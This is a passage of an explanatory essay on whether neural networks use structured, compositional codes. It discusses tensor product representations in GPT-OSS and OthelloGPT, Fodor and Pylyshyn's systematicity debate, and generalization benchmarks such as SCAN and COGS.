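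This test concerns the network's code, not its ability to learn. The network's training included the missing pairs, and only the formula was fitted without them. A network can have a regular code for familiar combinations and still fail on new ones.

### When the formula does better than the network

For the varied sentences, the reader reconstructed 96% exactly from the formula's vectors, but only 71% from the full stop's vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. This is surprising because the reader was trained only on GPT-OSS's own vectors, and the formula was trained only to approximate them.

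McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that GPT-OSS's code is a TPR with deviations. The reader learns to use the regular part, but the deviations sometimes cause errors. The formula reproduces only the regular part, so the reader makes fewer mistakes, much as someone who learned the alphabet from bad handwriting can read print easily.

This is good evidence that the reader relies on a regular code, which must be present in GPT-OSS's vectors because the reader had nothing else to learn from. But the comparison is uneven. The formula starts from the actual words of the sentence, so it includes any word that GPT-OSS has lost by the time it reaches the full stop. Some of the 25-point difference could therefore come from information that GPT-OSS has lost rather than kept imprecisely.

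The part of the vector that the formula misses may also be useful. Much of language is neither fully regular nor fully discrete, and this part might carry statistical associations between words. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted TPRs to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The fit explained more than 90% of the variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors, but for ordinary language models they report only that it exceeded 60%. So a formula can reproduce what a network does on a task and still miss a considerable part of what its vectors contain.

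### Directions as parts of a product

If networks do use TPRs, this would explain why simpler methods of studying them work. For example, Zhang and McCoy show that a TPR automatically produces analogies like "car is to cars as apple is to apples", discussed in the section on conceptual spaces. The lists 2 1 7 and 2 5 7 differ only in the second position, so subtracting the first list's code from the second's leaves only (5 − 1) ⊗ second. The codes for 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 have the same difference. In small networks that copied or reversed lists, analogies of this kind picked out the right list 99.2% of the time. Similarly, a linear classifier that extracts a sentence's subject from a vector performs an unbinding, and one can calculate its weights from the fitted formula.

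The directions in the previous section may therefore be parts of larger structures. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) investigated this in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states (empty, the current player's or the opponent's) of each of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues treated the squares as roles and the states as fillers. Their probe recovered the board state with 99% accuracy, and when they replaced one square's filler with another, the model's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules of Othello require.

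They also point out that the probe needs only 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate directions. But only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer, so two directions per square are enough. Those take 65,536 parameters, and the TPR uses about 14% fewer. The role vectors are better evidence for shared structure. They form a curved surface that reflects the rows and columns of the board, although the probe was given no information about how the squares were arranged.

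### Testing Fodor's own criteria

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) tested five image-recognition networks against some of the conditions that Fodor had set for concepts in a 1998 book. The experiments used 18 classes of simple pictures, each with an invented name and a different combination of one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. A "dax", for example, consisted of smooth ovals in a horizontal row.

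| Fodor's condition | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to the right things in the world | Change one feature of a picture and check the name | About 98% correct |
| A concept is the same in every combination | Train a detector for "vertical" on ovals and test it on other shapes | About 75% correct, and better after training on more combinations |
| One can remove a part and leave the others intact | Erase the layout from the vector and check whether detectors still find the shape | Largely passed |
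| Concepts cause behaviour | Erase the layout and check whether the network can still name classes that differ only in layout | All five networks failed, because they still could |

The last result seems to contradict the successful edits in GPT-OSS. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might represent "oval" and "horizontal" alongside a separate concept for the combination, and use the combined concept to name the picture. That would be a real failure by Fodor's standards. But Lovering and Pavlick had erased only the most prominent direction for each feature, so the network could have used layout information that remained in other directions. Erasing more directions also damaged the other features.

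The edits in GPT-OSS make it more plausible that the concept only seemed to have no effect because the intervention was incomplete. Changes of role in that model also often failed when the researchers edited only one token's vector, but worked when they edited every vector that held the information. The pictures are also an easier case than sentences, because a horizontal oval is the same as an oval that is horizontal, so there is no order to represent.

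### Eliminating, implementing or approximating symbols

McCoy and colleagues use their results to compare three positions in the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn began. *Eliminativism* holds that a theory of the mind can do without symbols, which at best describe roughly what networks do. *Implementationalism* holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one. *Limitivism*, Smolensky's position since 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realize them only approximately. (Fodor and Pylyshyn used "eliminativist" for a more radical view, which rejects mental representations altogether. In their sense, connectionists were not eliminativists.)

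The evidence counts most against eliminativism. Nobody built roles and fillers into GPT-OSS, yet describing its vectors in those terms predicts what the model will do after they are edited, which describing them in terms of words alone does not. An eliminativist can still reply that this concerns only how networks represent structures. Transformers don't normally compute tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues don't explain how a network produces these codes, how later layers process them, or how they arise during training. The processing could be as unlike symbol manipulation as Smolensky thinks.

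McCoy and colleagues prefer limitivism to implementationalism mainly because their edits worked only 90.3% of the time and because the reader did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. The first result is weak evidence, since the edits came from a fitted formula, and any flaw in the fit would make some of them fail even if GPT-OSS were a perfect symbol system. The reader's results are stronger evidence, despite the uneven comparison. An implementationalist could argue that every physical symbol system is approximate, including a chip whose voltages are never exactly right. But a chip restores its voltages at each step, and nobody has shown that GPT-OSS does the same for its roles and fillers. Limitivism is hard to test, because McCoy and colleagues don't specify which limit they mean. They list more training, larger networks, higher precision, sharper rounding and less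 noise as possibilities.

The choice of roles also limits what the study can show. People supplied the roles, using what they already knew about English grammar and the order of operations in arithmetic, and the formula can fit the vectors even when the roles contain more information than the network uses. A good fit therefore shows that some TPR describes the vectors, but not which TPR does, or which of the related codes the network uses. The tasks were also narrow, because a short symbolic program could solve each one perfectly, and no such program exists for most ordinary uses of language. An earlier version of the method, from 2020, found roles without human help in a small recurrent network, but nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

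None of this fully answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why thought is always systematic. A symbol system has to be systematic because it builds every thought from the same parts, whereas a network's systematicity can depend on its task. For example, the network designs that learned the positions of items when trained to reverse a list largely ignored them when trained only to sort it. Training on language may push a network towards representing roles and fillers because language is full of them, but then the systematicity comes from the people who wrote the text, and we would still need to explain why their thought is systematic.

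## Why structured representations do not guarantee generalization to new combinations

A network has a *compositional code* if its vectors break down into reusable parts, as the edits in GPT-OSS suggest its vectors do. It shows *compositional behaviour* if it correctly handles new combinations of familiar parts, as people do when they first hear the phrase "purple walrus". The code does not guarantee the behaviour, and many networks have failed tests of new combinations. The withheld pairs in the previous section do not show whether the network can handle new combinations, because the researchers hid the pairs from their own formula but not from the network.

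### A lookup table with a missing row

McCoy and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain how a system can have a compositional code without compositional behaviour. Their example is word2vec, a 2013 system that learns one vector for each word. If its vectors obey the equation king − man + woman = queen, an analogy of the same kind as "car is to cars as apple is to apples", then its code is compositional.

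Word2vec is only a lookup table, and training adjusts each row separately. If the training text never contains "queen", the table has no useful row for it. Anyone could work out where "queen" should be from the rows for "king", "man" and "woman", but word2vec does not do this calculation.

Most networks compute their vectors rather than look them up, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the explanation applies to these networks. But an earlier version of their method found roles and fillers in recurrent networks trained on SCAN, a task where similar networks had failed badly on some new combinations.

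### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into actions, so that "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained 180 recurrent network designs, and the table shows the best average result on each test.

| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
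|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks relied on having been trained on an action within longer sequences. In training, the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", but JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump". In one network, training had not placed the vector for "jump" near those of the other verbs. Its cosine similarity with the closest command was only 0.15, compared with 0.73 between "run" and "look".

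A network that had learned a rule such as "*x* twice means do *x* two times" would need no further examples of "jump". The best network got 38.3% of the new "jump" commands right after training on 8 different combinations, and 88.4% after 32. Even the success with "turn left" didn't seem to come from using a rule. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

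Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the "jump" test may be too opaque, because the network has little evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better, but their errors suggested that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

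### Hedgehogs as subjects and objects

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English. Networks had to translate a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that identifies who ate and what was eaten. In training, "hedgehog" occurred only as a subject, but the test included sentences where it was the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covered 21 kinds of difference from the training sentences, with 1,000 sentences for each. In one kind, clauses were nested up to two deep in training and three to twelve deep in the test.

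Small transformers and recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on sentences with new combinations. The models did worse on new sentence structures than on familiar words in new positions. Accuracy also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points.

Some of these failures may come mostly from the format of the formulas rather than their meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the format strongly affect the scores. COGS numbers each thing by the position of its word, so the hedgehog is *x*₁ in the first sentence above and *x*₄ in the second. Twelve layers of "Emma said that" put 36 words before the innermost clause, so the correct answer may contain numbers that the network never had to write in training.

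High scores on generalization tests can also be misleading. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the COGS tests that put new words in familiar structures only require a network to fill in fixed templates. A program can pass these tests without any general way of building a sentence's meaning from its parts.

### Practice with many small grammars

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni, who also created SCAN, changed the training instead of the network. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one task, the network might be given the meanings of "jump", "jump twice" and "skip", and then have to produce the meaning of "skip twice". Memorizing the meanings doesn't help because they change from task to task,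 so the network has to work them out from the examples and combine them.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples in an invented language and then answered 10 questions. Their answers followed the rules in 80.7% of cases, and the network's did in 82.4%. When the answer had to be longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. A simpler version of the training, which shuffled the meanings of words, brought error rates below 1% on the SCAN and COGS tests of new words and new word combinations, but those tests did not include new sentence structures.

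Lake and Baroni present this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It refutes the claim that ordinary networks cannot behave systematically, but it leaves open why thought is always systematic, because the network's systematic behavior came from its training. A transformer trained only to copy its examples predicted people's answers far less well. Correct answers also don't show whether the network represents "skip" as a symbol, a point in a continuous space, or something in between.

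### More data or more varied data

The low COGS scores come from networks with about 10 million parameters trained only on COGS, so they are a poor guide to current language models. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) observes that the usual response to poor generalization has been to enlarge the training data until a model rarely encounters anything new, which reduces how much it has to generalize. A model trained on much of the internet has seen "jump twice" and may well have seen SCAN itself, so a good score doesn't show that it can handle new combinations.

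Early studies of scale gave mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020) found that adding training examples kept improving performance on new combinations, but that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes 2022 experiments with pretrained language models of increasing size. When the models were fine-tuned, larger ones generally did no better or did worse. When the models were given examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them.

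More recent experiments control exactly which combinations a network sees. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two properties of a picture, such as its colour and its shape. With three values for each property and only three of the nine combinations in training, four times as many pictures still left accuracy 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. More varied combinations helped much more:

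| Share of combinations in training | What the vectors are like | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | They do not reliably separate the values of each property | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | A linear classifier trained on all combinations can read each property | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Each is close to a sum of one vector per property | Over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the network's vectors contain the colour and the shape, but the network often gets new combinations wrong. Being able to read a concept from a vector is therefore weak evidence that the network can use that concept in a new setting.

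A robot experiment showed a similar dependence on variety. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned a third of the commands that a small vocabulary allows. They succeeded at 85.1% of the goals they had not learned when the vocabulary allowed 180 commands, but only 29% when it allowed 48. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands (16 instead of 60), so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

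Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more optimistic about scale in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They defined each task by adding together a few modules, which are sets of weights, to form a small network. The network under test has to reproduce the small network's outputs. With 16 modules and three in each task, there are 560 possible selections, and the strength of each module can also vary. As the number of tasks and the size of the network grew, ordinary networks learned to perform tasks they had never trained on, even in experiments that withheld 99% or more of the tasks.

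A theorem in the paper suggests why larger families of tasks might help. The number of units needed for a general solution grows only linearly with the number of modules, while the number needed to memorize every task grows exponentially. The theorem proves that a general solution exists, but not that training will find it.

This optimism also depends on which modules appear in training and how they are combined. Every module has to occur, and modules that occurred only rarely lowered performance. If some modules occur only with one another, several different rules can fit the training tasks perfectly but give different answers on the rest, and no amount of data of the same kind can determine which rule is right.

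The two studies conflict less than their percentages suggest. One percent of a million tasks is 10,000 tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also gave the network information about which modules each task used, while the image networks had to extract colour and shape from pixels.

### Whether new combinations require separate directions

Redhardt and colleagues varied how they described a task to the network and tested whether a linear formula could recover the modules from the network's activations. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the formula did worse than always guessing the average.

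| Description of the task | Modules recovered from the description | Modules recovered from the activations | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain list of modules | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A sentence that names them | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A list scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| A few worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The networks that succeeded had untangled the modules even when the description was scrambled. Some networks failed even though they received a plain list, and the formula could no longer recover that list from their deeper layers. A compositional code at the input therefore does not guarantee generalization to new combinations, because later layers can lose it.

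Image generators show a weaker version of the same pattern. Redhardt and colleagues gave four of them prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt", and used a linear classifier to recover the parts of the prompt from the activations. The classifier's performance accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in the generators' success between types of prompt.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under certain conditions, generalizing to new combinations requires each vector to be a sum of one part per concept, with the changes that different concepts make to it at right angles. They assume that each concept has two values and that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent predicts its value from the vector. They also require the classifiers to be right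 about every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on.

A small example shows why the angles matter. Both of these codes are compositional because changing red to blue always adds one fixed vector, and changing a square to a circle always adds another.

| Code | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
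| Right angles | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Skewed | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 1) | (1.8, 1) |

Suppose a colour classifier is trained on every combination except the red circle. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two colours. In both codes, a shape is classified as blue if its first number is above 0.5. In the right-angled code, the red circle's first number is 0, so it is correctly classified as red. In the skewed code, the number is 0.8, so it is classified as blue. A correct rule exists for the skewed code (subtract 0.8 times the second number from the first), but training on the other three combinations does not produce it.

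A network can therefore fail for a different reason from word2vec, which has no vector for the missing word. The skewed code has the right vector for the red circle, but the classifier mislabels it.

Uselis and colleagues found that widely used image models only partly meet the theorem's requirements. Sums of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the models' vectors, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models closer to the ideal did better on new combinations, but this is a correlation, and better training could improve both the structure and the performance. The requirement of identical probabilities is also very strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization, so a network might handle most new combinations without meeting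 it.

The theorem supports separate directions for separate concepts. A direction can also represent a continuous concept, such as latitude, so separate directions are not evidence of discreteness.

Such a sum would not solve the hedgehog problem either. If "subject" and "object" are two concepts whose values are nouns, the vectors for "hedgehog as subject" and "hedgehog as object" can be unrelated. Tensor product representations avoid this weakness.

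### What making the code discrete changes

The networks that failed on SCAN already received discrete symbols. Every word was a separate token, so no network could confuse "jump" with a slightly distorted "walk". They lacked a way to treat all verbs alike. Rounding vectors to fixed states, as attractor networks do, corrects small errors but does not make a network treat all verbs alike.

The effect of rounding on new combinations also depends on what the network rounds. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes. If the network rounded each vector to the nearest entry in a list of familiar combinations, it would turn a new combination, such as a red triangle, into a familiar one, such as a red square. If it instead used separate lists for colours and shapes, 20 entries would cover all 100 combinations. The benefit would then come mainly from separating colour from shape, which the network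 must do before rounding.

*Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns continuous representations into discrete labels. A continuous network first divides a picture into objects, and each object into blocks of numbers for properties such as colour. A clustering program then groups the values of each block, and each new value gets the label, such as A3, of the nearest stored example. Stammer and colleagues report that the discrete step preserves performance, but it does not clearly improve accuracy. Its main advantage is that people can inspect and correct the labels, for example by merging two clusters that both mean purple.

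This result shows that the tasks could be done without the detail that rounding removed. The original code may still have been continuous, since the clustering was done afterwards. The codebook networks described earlier, which learned to use discrete vectors during training, did slightly worse than ordinary networks.

A poor result from a discrete network can also reflect how hard such networks are to train. Lorello and Lippi's *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* explains that training relies on measuring how a tiny change in a weight affects the error. If a network rounds both 0.30 and 0.31 to 0, the change has no effect, and the earlier layers get no information about how to improve. One remedy is to calculate the effect as if there were no rounding, but this can be misleading when rounding changes a number by a lot. Another is to start with soft rounding and sharpen it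 gradually, but the outcome depends on the sharpening schedule. Lorello and Lippi also suspect that common kinds of learned discrete code do not combine easily into larger structures.

### The case for graded codes

Graded similarity can support new combinations. When "jump" occurred in many SCAN commands, its vector lay close to those of the other basic commands, as the vector for "run" did. The networks then handled new commands containing "jump" almost perfectly. Similarity seems to have partly served the purpose that the category "verb" serves in a grammar.

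Some parts of language also do not follow the rules that these tests reward. COGS trains networks on sentences like "Jane shipped the cake to John" and tests whether they understand "Jane shipped John the cake". The same rule would turn "She donated a painting to the museum" into "She donated the museum a painting", which many English speakers reject. The part of a network's vectors that a tensor product formula does not capture may help with such patterns. McCoy and colleagues propose looking for codes with blended fillers, but have so far fitted only codes with separate fillers.

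The people in the 2023 experiment also broke the rules in about a fifth of their answers, often by translating each word into exactly one symbol. A network trained on a mixture of rule-based and biased answers predicted their responses better than one trained only on rule-based answers. A symbolic program that included the same biases did equally well, so this result doesn't favour continuous codes. In a second task, people guessed the meanings of invented phrases without any examples, and the network predicted their answers much better than the program did. But the network had learned from other people's answers to that task, while the program had only three biases that the researchers had written in. The result is good evidence for learning people's habits from data, but weaker evidence that those habits need a continuous code.
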